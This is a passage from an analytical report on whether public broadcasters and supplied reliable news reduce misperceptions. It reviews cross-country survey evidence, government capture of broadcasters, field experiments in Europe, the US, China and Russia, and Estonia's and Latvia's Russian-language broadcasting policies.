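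| Italy | −0.11 | 0.14 |

Public television did best in Norway, Japan and the United Kingdom, where broadcasters drew most of their income from public money. It did worst in Italy and South Korea, where broadcasters relied more on commercial revenue. The British and Norwegian broadcasters also scored highest on legal independence from government, and Italy's Rai scored lowest. Rai was the only public broadcaster whose regular viewers knew less than similar non-viewers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

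Channel 4 in the United Kingdom is publicly owned but earns most of its money from advertising. Its effect was 0.08, between those of the BBC and the commercial channel ITV.

Soroka and colleagues say that they cannot confirm these patterns statistically with so few countries. The evidence on independence is even more limited because South Korea had no independence score. Better-funded broadcasters also tend to be more independent, so the comparison cannot show whether a well-funded broadcaster under political control would inform people, or whether an independent one funded by advertising would.

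Matching does not remove selection on traits that the survey did not measure. The negative figure for ITV suggests that some selection remains, and Soroka and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may partly reflect who chooses to watch. Their ordinary regression gave somewhat larger effects than matching did, so the estimates shrink as comparisons become more careful. Nobody knows how much further they would shrink with perfect information about viewers.

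### Less favourable evidence

A panel study of Norwegian voters, described by Soroka and colleagues, makes Norway's result look weaker. The political scientist Anders Todal Jenssen found no sign in it that following the news on the public broadcaster NRK was more informative than following commercial news. Panels have an advantage here because researchers can see whether the same person's knowledge grows. Another panel, in Denmark and the Netherlands, did find that viewers of public television learned more about the European Union, but only in certain conditions. An analysis of 35 cases across Europe found gains only among the people who knew least to begin with.

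The evidence on false beliefs is also mixed. When researchers tested claims about the war in Ukraine in 19 countries, they found that watching television news did not improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The 2022 survey did not measure this ability, and the war was a subject on which a foreign government was actively spreading falsehoods. The finding counts against any general claim that television news protects people from false beliefs. It counts less clearly against public channels, because they and commercial channels performed so differently in 2022.

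A Swedish panel found that people who got their news largely from television held more misperceptions. That conflicts with the results for Sweden in 2022, when the heaviest viewers of television news held fewer (−0.38), and the heaviest viewers of public television fewer still (−0.56). One possible reason is that people who rely on television often get little news from other sources. Van Aelst and colleagues estimated the link with television while holding newspaper reading constant, whereas a comparison of whole news diets does not separate watching television from not reading newspapers. The subjects of the false claims may also matter.

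Public broadcasters can also pass on falsehoods. A German study found that politicians' false claims often went unchallenged on public television. A reporter can quote a minister accurately and still leave viewers believing a false claim, because the quotation exposes them to it without making them less likely to accept it. German users of public television nevertheless held far fewer misperceptions in 2022 (−0.94). The two findings are compatible because the survey asked about vaccines and the climate, on which journalists can consult a scientific consensus, and not about the sort of claim a politician makes about a rival's budget.

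### From viewers to whole countries

Comparing viewers with non-viewers may also understate a public broadcaster's effect. If its news is good, commercial rivals may spend more on their own news to compete for viewers, which would also benefit people who never watch the public broadcaster. Researchers have to compare countries to detect this effect.

*Resilience to Online Disinformation* (Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, 2020) compares eighteen Western democracies. It proposes seven conditions that make a country less resilient: a polarised society, populist politics, low trust in news, weak public broadcasting, audiences scattered across many outlets, a large advertising market, and heavy use of social media for news. The countries fell into three groups. Twelve, mostly in northern and western Europe, had favourable conditions. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain were more polarised and trusted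 the news less. The United States was in a group of its own, with almost all conditions unfavourable.

The researchers then tested which conditions predicted how many people said that in the past week they had come across stories made up for political or commercial reasons. Low trust in news, heavy social media use and a large market were predictors, but the strength of public broadcasting was not once the researchers took the other conditions into account.

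This result is weak evidence against public broadcasting. With seven conditions and only eighteen countries, it is hard to separate the effects of conditions that overlap, and strong public broadcasters tend to be in small markets where many people share the same news sources. A broadcaster might also work through one of the other conditions, for example by raising trust in news, and holding trust constant would then hide that effect. But the result also doesn't support the idea that funding a broadcaster is enough to protect a country.

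Humprecht and colleagues point out a more serious flaw in their outcome measure. People who believe a made-up story do not report it as made up, so a population that believed every such story would appear perfectly safe.

### When a government takes over the broadcaster

That flaw matters most where the falsehoods come from a trusted channel. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* extends the framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, where politicians have dismantled democratic safeguards to varying degrees. It adds a measure of media capture, or control of the media by political elites. The measure combines expert ratings of censorship, self-censorship, bias and the freedom to criticise the government, and higher scores mean less capture. In data from before 2020, Slovakia scored 0.80, Czechia 0.64, Poland 0.32 and Hungary 0.10.

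The addition changes how one should read the other indicators. Poles trusted the news more than their three neighbours did, which the original framework counts as resilience, but trusting a captured broadcaster makes people more vulnerable. The original index of broadcasting strength has a similar problem. It combines audience share with public revenue, so a propaganda channel with a large budget and many viewers would score well.

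The statistical test of this argument is less convincing than the argument, partly because it estimates ten effects from twenty countries. Read literally, its coefficients also imply that where capture is worst, higher trust goes with fewer reported encounters with made-up stories. The conclusion drawn from them is the opposite, that trust combined with capture goes with more exposure. The coefficients would make sense if people who trust a captured broadcaster fail to notice its falsehoods, but then a survey of what people noticed cannot measure the damage.

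In Poland, the Law and Justice party turned the public broadcaster TVP into what many on the left regarded as the party's official channel. The party was still in power in 2022, when the Polish respondents who used TVP most held more misperceptions than other people. Selection may be at work here too, since government supporters probably preferred TVP and may already have doubted climate science. After Law and Justice left power in December 2023, a new government began to restore the broadcaster's independence.

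In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party returned to power in 2010 and then took control of almost all the country's media. According to one researcher, Russia had little need to spread disinformation there because the public broadcaster was already doing so. Yet about 60 per cent of Hungarians got news from RTL Klub, a foreign-funded commercial channel that stressed its distance from the government. In Poland, the most widely used outlet was also a foreign-owned commercial channel, TVN, which was critical of the government. A strategy of supplying trusted information needs a trustworthy source that many people watch, and the public broadcaster was not such a source in either country.

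A broadcaster's position can change quickly, as it did in Slovakia. Slovakia did best of the four on the pre-2020 data, and Slovaks rated their public broadcaster, RTVS, the most objective news source. The state abolished its licence fee in 2023, and in 2024 the government of Robert Fico closed RTVS and set up a successor, STVR, under rules that critics say give politicians more control.

The formula from the previous section shows why capture is worse than the loss of a good channel. A closed broadcaster stops adding reliable news, but a captured one keeps its frequencies, budget and many of its habitual viewers while it begins to add false items, which raises m, the false share of the news. Suppose an evening's news has 20 reliable items and viewers accept 60 per cent of them, or 12. If half of the items become false and viewers accept 50 per cent of those, they accept 6 true items and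 5 false ones, a net gain of 1. The trust that the broadcaster built up in better years does harm here because it keeps acceptance of the false items high.

### Who approves of public news and who stays away

The Reuters Institute's *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026) reports a survey in 26 countries on whether news from public broadcasters has a positive or negative effect on national life. On average, 37 per cent of respondents said positive, 22 per cent said negative, and 35 per cent took a mixed view. Opinion was most favourable in Norway, where 58 per cent said positive and 10 per cent negative, and least favourable in Serbia, where 22 per cent said positive and 45 per cent negative. In 2025, Serbian protesters had demonstrated against the public broadcaster RTS, accusing it of bias towards the government.

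Opinion was also negative on balance in Croatia, France, Italy and Slovakia, and about evenly divided in Czechia, Poland and the United Kingdom. In Slovakia, people on the left, in the centre and on the right all had a negative view on balance. In Italy, where many observers think the government has tightened its control of Rai, left-wing respondents were more negative than right-wing ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The survey did not include this question in Hungary.

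Among people with a negative view of public news, 71 per cent objected to the influence of politicians and other interests. Another common complaint, made by 47 per cent, was that the news was not trustworthy, and between 36 and 45 per cent said it was out of touch, focused too much on certain issues or offered too narrow a range of opinions. Few objected to its effect on commercial competitors. Even among people with a positive view, a majority considered public news free of commercial or political influence in only three countries, Australia, Sweden and the United States.

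People may perceive political influence on public broadcasters even when there is none. British opinion on whether such influence existed was evenly divided in 2026, although in 2022 the link between public television and fewer misperceptions was stronger in the United Kingdom than almost anywhere else. But whether viewers accept information depends on what they think of its source, so even an unfair suspicion can weaken a strategy of supplying trusted information.

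People who do not use public news are also more suspicious of it. In the United Kingdom, 39 per cent of people who used BBC news thought that public service news was good for the country, compared with 14 per cent of people who did not use it. The figures were 66 and 36 per cent for NRK in Norway, and 52 and 22 per cent for NHK in Japan. These gaps may be selection effects.

Opinion of public broadcasters also differs by political position. British respondents on the left were positive by a margin of 18 points, and those on the right were negative by 36. Even in Finland, where opinion is favourable overall, the positive margin was 63 points on the left and 18 on the right. People on the right also held more misperceptions about vaccines and the climate in 2022, so public broadcasters are least popular among the people who would have the most to learn from them on those two subjects.

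The Reuters Institute found, however, that the critics are often people with little interest in news of any kind. Of those who do not trust news in general, 44 per cent thought that public news had a negative effect and 21 per cent a positive one. Another channel will do little for people who avoid the news altogether. People with less education avoid it more often, but their knowledge also rose most with public television use in 2022. This suggests that broadcasters could raise knowledge most among viewers they find hard to attract.

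The averages provide almost no information about linguistic minorities. About 40 per cent of people with a positive view said that public news represents diverse communities, but the published results do not show what members of those communities thought. A national broadcaster can be widely trusted and have a large audience and still fail people who do not follow its language well. Estonia and Latvia provide better evidence on linguistic minorities.

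### The American cut

In 2025, under the Trump administration, the US government eliminated about $1.1 billion of federal funding for public broadcasting instead of taking control of its programmes. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had passed this money on to stations, closed in early 2026. The television network PBS, the radio network NPR and above all local stations have since cut staff and output.

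Of the countries surveyed in 2026, the United States had the widest political divide over public news, although Americans on balance still thought it did more good than harm. Americans who approved of it were among the most enthusiastic in the survey about its quality and independence.

The cuts will probably have little effect on average on what Americans believe, since few of them relied on public television. Soroka and colleagues left the United States out of their main comparison for that reason. In 2022 the heaviest American users of public television held fewer misperceptions than non-users (−0.69) but knew no more about politics, although the questions about the United Nations and the European Commission did not favour Americans.

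The cuts could also provide better evidence than any of the surveys above. Some communities will lose their local station while similar ones keep theirs, and residents will not have chosen which group they are in. If researchers measured knowledge and misperceptions in both groups before and after the closures, they could estimate the effect of losing a public broadcaster with much less selection bias. Stations in poor or rural areas may be the most likely to close, so researchers would still need to make the comparison carefully.

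## Experiments that gave people reliable news

Experiments avoid the selection effects that complicate surveys of broadcasters' audiences, because researchers decide at random who gets the news. Experiments in Europe, the United States, Russia and China suggest that people who follow reliable news usually learn from it, but that few people start following it when they are only offered it.

### Two news accounts for two weeks

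In March 2024, researchers asked 3,395 users of Instagram or WhatsApp in France and Germany to follow two additional accounts for two weeks and switch on notifications. One group followed news organisations, and the other followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art, so that only the content differed. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak report in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025) that the news group ended up knowing more about current affairs and holding more accurate beliefs.

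They also recognised more true news stories, became better at telling true stories from false ones, and trusted the news and journalists more, according to UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* The university's account gives the direction of these gains but not their size. The size matters because, at the simulation's baseline, a 1.6-point rise in acceptance of reliable news is worth as much as ending all belief in falsehoods. The gain in discernment doesn't show how much acceptance of reliable news rose, since discernment also improves when people believe fewer false stories.

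Two features of the design make the result more convincing. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove that they were following the accounts. As Altay (2025) explained in a series of posts, the final survey also included questions about events, and true and false stories, that had appeared only after the first survey, so nobody could have known those answers in advance.

The effects were larger among people who followed the accounts and turned on notifications as asked. This is to be expected if the news caused the gains, but people who follow news accounts when asked may also be more interested in news than people who follow a cooking account when asked. Comparing the full groups is therefore safer.

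The accounts belonged to mainstream news organisations. The experiment compared news with other subjects. It did not compare public broadcasters with commercial outlets, so it supports supplying reliable news in general but cannot show whether public funding adds anything.

Magdalena Wojcieszak suggested that encouraging people to see verified news could do more good than reducing their exposure to junk. Her experiment had no group that saw less junk, but the American experiment on Facebook feeds allows a rough comparison. Removing posts by untrustworthy sources in the Facebook experiment did not measurably change beliefs, whereas adding two news accounts in hers did. Altay also described an experiment in Brazil in which people who used less video, audio and images on WhatsApp for three weeks saw less news, both true and false, but believed neither kind more or less than before.

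These comparisons favour supply, though the experiments took place in different countries and used different tests, and the American feeds held little untrustworthy content to begin with. Suppression might also protect trust in the news, an effect the American experiment could not detect. In two other experiments, with 2,735 people in total, Altay and colleagues found that seeing false news lowered this trust without making people worse at telling true from false.

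Just over half of the followers said that they would keep following the accounts. The true figure is probably lower, because they were stating an intention to the researchers who had asked them to follow the accounts. Some participants, especially on WhatsApp, had not known that they could get news there, which is an easy barrier to remove. Following the news did not reduce the time people spent on the platforms, according to UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills*, so the platforms would have no obvious commercial reason to resist.

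In *News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (2025), the same team, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, surveyed the same number of people in the same two countries. People who followed more news gained more knowledge between two rounds of questions. This could be because people who choose to follow more news would have learned more anyway, but that is less likely to be the whole explanation now that an experiment has produced a similar result.

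### Free newspapers that few people read

The French and German participants had agreed to follow the accounts. Researchers in the United States instead made reliable news free and let people choose whether to use it.

Andrew Trexler, a political scientist, invited randomly chosen voters in Chatham County, North Carolina, to join a study. About half of those who enrolled received a free two-month online subscription to The News & Observer, a Raleigh newspaper, during the 2022 election campaign. Only 19 of the recipients, or 3.8 per cent, ever logged in, and seven of those logged in only once, according to University at Buffalo's *Making Local News Free to Read Does Not Increase Readership* (2026).

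The newspaper then emailed the same people dozens of newsletters. They opened more than half of the emails, although about a quarter of the group unsubscribed. By the end, they knew no more about local or national politics than the control group, were no more likely to vote, and did not trust the media more.

The newsletters may have failed where the accounts in France and Germany worked because people can open an email without reading it. Only about 500 people received the newsletters, so a modest gain would also have been hard to detect. The newsletters came from one local paper, while the European accounts covered current affairs that people were likely to come across again elsewhere. Trexler thinks that many Americans see local newspapers as low-quality and not very relevant to them, and that price keeps only a minority from reading them.

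The response in Pennsylvania was even weaker. *Unsubscribed and undemanding* (Hopkins and Gorton, 2024) reports that 44 of the 2,529 people offered a free subscription to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette or the Philadelphia Inquirer accepted. Columbia Journalism Review's *They gave local news away for free. Virtually nobody wanted it* (2024) quotes some of the replies, including "no thanks! Fake News". A few of those who refused had evidently already made up their minds about the source, so the offer could not raise acceptance among them either.

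### Uncensored internet for Chinese students

People might respond more strongly to being given news where the state withholds it, since they have more to learn. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* by giving undergraduates in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for reaching foreign websites that China blocks. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students visited with the tools.

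The students came from two universities. Chen and Yang set aside 331 who already used such tools and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups. One group received free access, one received free access and encouragement to read foreign news, one received only the encouragement, and one received neither. The third group allowed the researchers to check whether their promotion of foreign news changed people's answers.

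Access alone had almost no effect. In a more detailed draft of their paper, Chen and Yang (2018) report that 55 per cent of the students given access alone activated the tool for bypassing censorship. By comparison, 86 per cent of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated that account within a week. More than a quarter of those who activated the censorship-bypassing tool hardly used it afterwards, and fewer than 5 per cent of the active users regularly read foreign news. Together, these shares mean that fewer than 2 per cent of all the students given access alone regularly read foreign news.

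The encouragement had two two-month phases. In the first, students received newsletters that described the blocked websites and explained that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently. The newsletters had no effect on reading. In the second, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Students who had activated the tool then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

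The students kept reading after the payments ended, 13 months before the final survey. They read more in weeks when the site had many stories that Chinese media had left out, and more than doubled their reading in the week the Panama Papers, a leak about hidden offshore wealth, became news. At the end, 52 per cent of the encouraged students either renewed the tool at their own expense or planned to buy a similar one. Nearly 21 per cent of the students given access alone also intended to renew. Almost none of them read foreign news, so part of the demand was for search engines, social media and entertainment.

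Reading changed what the students knew and believed. Those given both access and encouragement were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014, and their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3 per cent lower, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* They also became more pessimistic about economic growth. Learning about a protest clearly made their beliefs more accurate, but the pessimism did so only if their forecast turns out to be right.

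Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how useful uncensored news would be to them. Ignorance of foreign outlets was not the main obstacle, since the newsletters did not help. Fear probably wasn't either, since $2.50 is a small reward for taking a political risk. "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too," Yang told the American Economic Association for *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

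News also spread a little between roommates. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In a simulation based on these figures, giving many more students free access still left most of them uninformed, while giving everyone both access and encouragement informed nearly the whole student body. The simulation assumes that the government would not react.

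About 24 per cent of participants dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates in every group. The larger problem is that most participants attended an elite university, so people less interested in the wider world might have responded less, even to the quizzes.

### An independent channel in Russian cities

TV Rain was Russia's only independent television channel in 2016. Cable companies had dropped it two years earlier under government pressure, and it survived online behind a paywall. A month's subscription cost about 2 per cent of an average monthly income outside the big cities.

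*The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* (Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in 42 medium-sized cities. The researchers made the channel free for a month in 20 of them, starting 24 days before a parliamentary election. In 15 of those 20, they also advertised the offer on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The owners of local VKontakte groups in three cities refused the advertisement as too political, so the researchers placed it elsewhere.

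Free access without advertising did not change viewing. With advertising, page views on the channel's website rose by 11 per cent, but only about 1.1 per cent of residents had visited the site each day before the campaign. If visitors increased as much as page views, the campaign brought in about 400 more people a day in an average city, or one resident in 800.

The researchers measured votes rather than beliefs. On average, the campaign did not significantly change support for the ruling party, United Russia, but the party's vote fell in districts where it had been weak in 2011 and rose where it had been strong. In a district where 20 per cent of registered voters had backed the party in 2011, the fitted model implies about three more votes per hundred registered voters.

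It seems unlikely that so few new viewers caused such a large effect. Enikolopov and colleagues point out that the advertisements themselves, and the arguments that broke out beneath them, may have influenced people. VKontakte had shown the banner about six times per registered user. Of 381 comments responding to the advertisements, 81 were clearly hostile. The vote results may therefore reflect the reaction to a campaign for an opposition channel more than the effect of watching it.

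A second experiment, with individuals, has a similar problem. The researchers interviewed 1,211 people by telephone in cities outside the campaign and sent free subscription codes to two-thirds of them. About 14 per cent of those who received a code started watching TV Rain because of it. Among people who did not get their news from social media, the offer made people 25 percentage points less likely to say they had voted for United Russia. Even if every new viewer had abandoned the party, that would explain only about 14 of the 25 points. Existing viewers may also have watched more, but the estimate comes from about 190 people and is probably too high. Only 40 per cent of the original sample took part in the second interview.

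Among people who got news from social media, the offer had the opposite effect on supporters of United Russia, who became about a third more likely to vote for the party. Those who began to watch in that group were also mainly the party's supporters. Reliable news can thus reach people who disagree with it without persuading them.

Independent television seems to have had more influence when it was a normal part of Russian broadcasting. Enikolopov and colleagues cite an earlier study of the 1999 election, in which the ruling party's share of the vote was 8.9 percentage points lower where people could receive the independent channel NTV. Nobody had to subscribe to NTV or look for it online. The government took control of it after 2000, and TV Rain had to suspend its work inside Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the think tank CEPA.

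### Watching state television more carefully

In autumn 2023, Anton Shirikov and Georgiy Syunyaev asked Russians to watch news clips and count how often the clips showed Russia, its officials and other countries in a good or bad light. They describe the experiment in a memo for the academic network PONARS Eurasia. They did not ask people to give up state television, and never said that it was biased. Participants did 16 of these tasks over four weeks and answered a final survey two weeks later. The researchers recruited more than 2,000 people, and their paper, *Still Watching, Less Persuaded*, reports on 1,176.

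One group analysed clips from the main state channel, Rossiya-1, and from Kultura, which covers the arts. Another compared Rossiya-1 with RTVI, a private channel with more balanced news. The control group analysed only Kultura.

| Result in the final survey | Not shown RTVI | Compared Rossiya-1 with RTVI |
|---|---|---|
| Named RTVI as a news source | 9% | 23% |
| Chose RTVI for a further task | 10% | 20% |

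The second row compares the RTVI group with the control group only. Both groups that analysed Rossiya-1 approved less of the Russian authorities, worried more about the war and knew more of the recent headlines. They trusted state media no less and watched at least as much of it. Between 77 and 78 per cent reported watching Rossiya-1, against 72 per cent in the control group.

For the information score, this means that people added RTVI to their news but did not replace propaganda with it, which is the weaker of the two outcomes in the earlier table of 100 news items. But the lower support for the authorities suggests that people accepted less of what they continued to watch. Under a supply strategy, that would be a gain even if exposure stayed the same.

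Participants who approved of Putin also noticed that Rossiya-1 favoured the government, but they did not change what they watched. Only critics of Putin became more interested in RTVI. Shirikov offers an explanation in *Propaganda That Sells*. Most Russians he surveyed agreed that state outlets were neither independent nor neutral, but most also believed they reported accurately. Showing such viewers that a channel is biased tells them something they already know and do not mind.

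In research that Shirikov (2024) describes, Russians distinguished true stories from false ones fairly well but believed stories critical of the government much less often than propaganda. Whether they accepted a reliable report therefore depended heavily on which side it seemed to help. If a broadcaster's accurate reports mostly criticise the government these viewers support, its r will be low however carefully it checks its facts.

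### The demand problem

All these results reflect a limit on supply, which one can call the demand problem. Reliable news improves the beliefs only of people who take it up, so its effect on a population is

average gain = share who take it up × gain among those who do

The break-even gain of 1.6 points is an average across everyone. If only some people take up the new source and the rest do not change, those who take it up must gain more than 1.6 points on average.

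| Offer | Share who took it up | Gain each would need (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Free newspaper, Pennsylvania | 1.7% | 91 |
| Uncensored internet alone, Beijing (regular readers of foreign news) | under 2% | over 79 |
| Free newspaper, North Carolina | 3.8% | 42 |
| Free TV Rain code, Russia | 14% | 11 |
| Two news accounts, France and Germany (said they would continue) | just over 50% | 3 |

Someone who already accepts 60 per cent of reliable news can gain at most 40 percentage points, so the offers in the first three rows could not break even however good the news was. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of supplying news, because new readers also come across more reliable items and may pass them on, as the Beijing roommates did. It overstates the benefit in the last row, where everyone had already agreed to take part in a study.

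For the invented audience whose news is 40 per cent propaganda, the break-even gain was 33 points. Even if everyone who took up a new source accepted all reliable news, 83 per cent of the audience would have to take it up to reach that gain. If half the audience took it up, the broadcaster may do a great deal of good, but less than ending belief in the propaganda would.

Demand can be raised, however. In Russia, the offer raised viewing only when it was combined with advertising. In Beijing, a student could earn at most $10 from the quizzes, so offering them to 100,000 people would cost up to $1 million plus administration, which is small compared with the annual budget of Estonia's public broadcaster. But a government that paid citizens to follow its own public broadcaster might confirm their suspicions about it. The quizzes also seem to have worked because the students discovered reporting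 that they could not find elsewhere. Someone who can already watch a public channel for free but chooses not to may discover less.

Rahmani (2026) gave people in Tanzania a month's free access to 30 national newspapers through a mobile app. They read considerably more and learned more about politics, but they also came to view the regime more favourably. Nominally independent newspapers in authoritarian countries often censor themselves to avoid reprisals, so people who are encouraged to read them may learn true facts and still get a flattering picture of the government.

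### Audiences and broadcasters that the experiments missed

Most of the evidence on lasting effects comes from Beijing. The French and German experiment lasted two weeks, the Russian panel six weeks, and the newspaper trial in North Carolina two months. Knowledge of this month's news is out of date within a year, so a broadcaster needs people to keep coming back. Researchers in the successful trials also asked participants to follow accounts, complete tasks or answer quizzes for money, whereas a public broadcaster cannot ask its audience for proof, such as screenshots, that they are following the news.

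None of these trials isolated the effect of a public broadcaster, because the outlets were commercial newspapers, private channels or a mixture of mainstream organisations. The strong association between public television and accurate beliefs in Sweden and the United Kingdom has therefore not been tested directly in an experiment. Such a test would be difficult because almost everyone there can already receive public television, but researchers could randomly encourage some non-viewers to watch it.

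Minority-language audiences are also largely missing from these experiments. The closest experiments, in Latvia, tested the effects of Russian propaganda rather than reliable news. Hoyle (2023) showed ethnic Latvians and Russian speakers stories that portrayed Latvia as a failing country, in the style of the Kremlin-financed outlet Sputnik Latvia. The two groups responded in largely similar ways, which is evidence against the idea that Russian speakers are uniquely susceptible to such stories.

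In a later experiment, Hoyle (2024) gave Russian speakers Sputnik Latvia's stories about Russophobia, or hostility to Russians. Even brief exposure made them feel more discriminated against and identify more strongly with other Russian speakers. The result gives some support to suppression, since blocking an outlet prevents this effect on people who would otherwise have come across it. Such stories may also worsen the demand problem for a national broadcaster, because viewers who feel that the country is hostile to them have one more reason not to watch its news.

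## Estonia and Latvia: opposite decisions on Russian-language public broadcasting

Comparing Estonia and Latvia is a rough substitute for the missing experiment on minority-language audiences. Both countries have many Russian speakers who long relied on television from Moscow, and both blocked those channels after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Estonia also put more money into public broadcasting in Russian, while Latvia decided to end it. Latvia's decision does not take full effect until 1 January 2027, so most of the evidence comes from Estonia. Most of it is about what people watched and trusted, not how accurate their beliefs were.

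### Two audiences used to Moscow television

Migration within the Soviet Union turned Estonia into a country with two language communities. Russian speakers made up about 35 per cent of the population by the late 1980s and 28 per cent in 2016 (Jõesaar, *Day after*, 2017). In Latvia, roughly a third of residents are native Russian speakers, according to an estimate in Meduza's *Latvia bans its public broadcaster from producing regular Russian-language content* (2026).

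Estonia stopped relaying Russian channels over its own transmitters in 1993 and 1994. No private company seriously tried to launch a national channel in Russian, since a small minority in a small country could not pay for one. Cable operators carried channels from Russia instead, and soon offered more than a hundred.

In the summer of 2014, researchers telephoned 505 Estonians and 495 non-Estonians, nearly all of whom would have been Russian speakers. Saar Poll's *Current events and different sources of information* (2014) reports that 72 per cent of the non-Estonians considered Russian television an important source of news, while 32 per cent said the same of Estonian Television, the main public channel. Reliance on Russian television was highest among people aged 55 to 64 (85 per cent) and lowest among those under 25 (53 per cent), so its audience would probably have shrunk over time even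 without a change of policy.

The interviews began twelve days after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, when Russian and Western media were giving contradictory accounts. Asked who was responsible, 38 per cent of non-Estonians named the Ukrainian government and 5 per cent the Russian government. Among Estonians, 5 per cent named the Ukrainian government and 34 per cent the Russian government. A Dutch court found in 2022 that the missile had come from territory held by Russian-backed separatists, so more than a third of non-Estonians had believed a false account.

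Among non-Estonians, 24 per cent of those who mainly followed Estonian-language media blamed Ukraine, compared with 43 per cent of those who followed traditional Russian media. The first group had only 65 people, and those who felt closer to Estonia had probably chosen its media for that reason. In that group, 54 per cent could not say who was responsible, and neither could 58 per cent of people who followed media in several languages. Adding a reliable source to an unreliable one seems to have left many in this last group in doubt, which protects people from the falsehood but does not give them the true account.

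People's choice of news source also depended on the subject. Of the non-Estonians who had followed the war in Ukraine, 66 per cent named Russian television as a main source and 13 per cent named Estonian Television. Of those who had followed that year's European Parliament elections, 33 per cent named Russian television and 37 per cent named Estonian Television, even though its programmes were mostly in Estonian. A domestic channel therefore had a better chance of competing on news about Estonia than on world news.

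ICDS's *Estonia's "Virtual Russian World"* (2015) describes 44 interviews with Russian speakers, experts and politicians in five Estonian towns. After work, people mainly wanted good entertainment in their own language, and they watched whatever news came between the shows. They trusted no source completely and phoned relatives and friends to check what they had heard. So few interviews cannot represent 300,000 people, but they suggest a difficulty for both strategies. A new news programme does not replace the entertainment, and blocking a channel removes it along with the propaganda.

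The audience is also far from uniform. Lauk and Jõesaar (2017), in *Are the two different information spaces in Estonia getting closer*, describe four groups of Russian speakers in Estonia:

| Group | Share | Language and media |
|---|---|---|
| Well integrated | about 20% | Fluent in Estonian, regular users of Estonian media and local Russian-language media |
| Moderately integrated | 33% | About 40% can communicate in Estonian, occasional news users |
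| Poorly integrated | 26% | 90% neither speak Estonian nor follow Estonian media, oriented towards channels from Russia |
| Poorly adapted | 21% | No Estonian, little interest in any domestic media |

Only the first group knew the Estonian-language media well. Public news in Estonian effectively did not reach the last two groups, which made up nearly half of the total.

### Estonia's decision to launch ETV+

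Estonian politicians argued about a Russian-language public channel for more than twenty years. Opponents said it would cost too much, could not compete with rich Russian channels, and would weaken the motivation to learn Estonian. Some thought Russian speakers would in time learn Estonian and watch Estonian programmes. Their Estonian improved, but a survey published in 2011 found that only 14 per cent of non-Estonians preferred Estonian media, and 21 per cent preferred domestic media in Russian. The share of Russian speakers who watched any ERR channel in a given week fell from 40 per cent in 2006 to below 20 per cent in 2015.

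The national security argument appeared only in 2007, after riots over the removal of a Soviet war memorial from central Tallinn. According to Index on Censorship's *Estonia's third channel struggles to connect with Russian speakers* (2016), the government nearly founded a Russian-language channel, but Prime Minister Andrus Ansip said it was too difficult to compete with Russian television. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 revived the plan. Parliament approved it that November and added €2.53 million to ERR's 2015 budget, about €7 for each native Russian speaker in the country.

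ETV+ went on air on 28 September 2015. In its first week it attracted 294,000 viewers, of whom 217,000 were ethnic Estonians. Estonians outnumber everyone else by more than two to one, which partly explains their majority in the audience. But the channel also reached a larger share of Estonians, about 24 per cent, than of non-Estonians, for whom the government had created it and of whom it reached 19 per cent. Some of the Russian speakers interviewed in 2015 were curious about the channel but suspected that it was counter-propaganda.

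By May 2017, ETV+ reached 40 per cent of Russian speakers each week, counting anyone who watched for at least one minute. It had only 1.7 per cent of their viewing time, or about four minutes a day for someone who watches four hours. Over roughly the same period, the share of the five main Russian channels fell from 56.3 to 51.3 per cent. Even if all of ETV+'s viewing time had come from those channels, it would account for only about a third of that fall.

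Jõesaar reports that trust in ERR among Russian speakers was lowest around 2014 and 2015, after the annexation of Crimea, and had risen again by the time of a survey published in 2017. He thinks it reasonable to assume that ETV+ contributed. It may have, but trust that drops during a crisis often recovers as the crisis fades. ERR's focus groups give more direct evidence of what the channel offered. Local news was its most watched programming, and participants said they watched mainly for local content, which Moscow television could not supply. They found some of this content "raw" compared with what other broadcasters made.

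### The surveys around the 2022 ban

Estonia issued its order to stop carrying Russian channels one day after the invasion. Over the following weeks the government office commissioned a series of surveys, and ERR News reported the results in *Survey* (March 2022) and *Survey* (April 2022). The table gives the answers of respondents of "other nationalities", most of whom are Russian speakers.

| Answer | Late February or early March | Mid-March | Late March |
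|---|---|---|---|
| Kremlin-controlled television among three most important sources | 37% | 32% | 19% |
| Consider those channels reliable | 36% | – | 25% |
| Trust Russian media as a whole | 40% | – | 30% |
| Trust Russian coverage of the war | 34% | 27% | no significant change |

If the first row measures exposure and the second measures acceptance, susceptibility fell from about 13 per cent to 5 per cent within a month. This is only a rough guide, because people could name a channel as an important source without having encountered a falsehood on it, and those who named these channels often trusted them.

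The 18-point fall in the first row and the 11-point fall in the second are probably too large to be sampling error. The last survey had 1,256 respondents, and if three in ten were non-Estonians, the margin of error on a change between two such surveys would be about six percentage points. The five-point fall between late February and mid-March is within that margin.

The cause of these changes is much harder to establish. The invasion could have produced them without any ban. In another series of survey answers, trust in Russian channels fell from 39 per cent in early February to 27 per cent in mid-March. Trust in Russian coverage of the war fell mainly in the first half of March, then levelled off while the channels stayed blocked. This looks more like a reaction to a shocking event than the gradual effect of losing a source. But the ban began at almost the same time as the invasion, and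 no survey was taken between the two.

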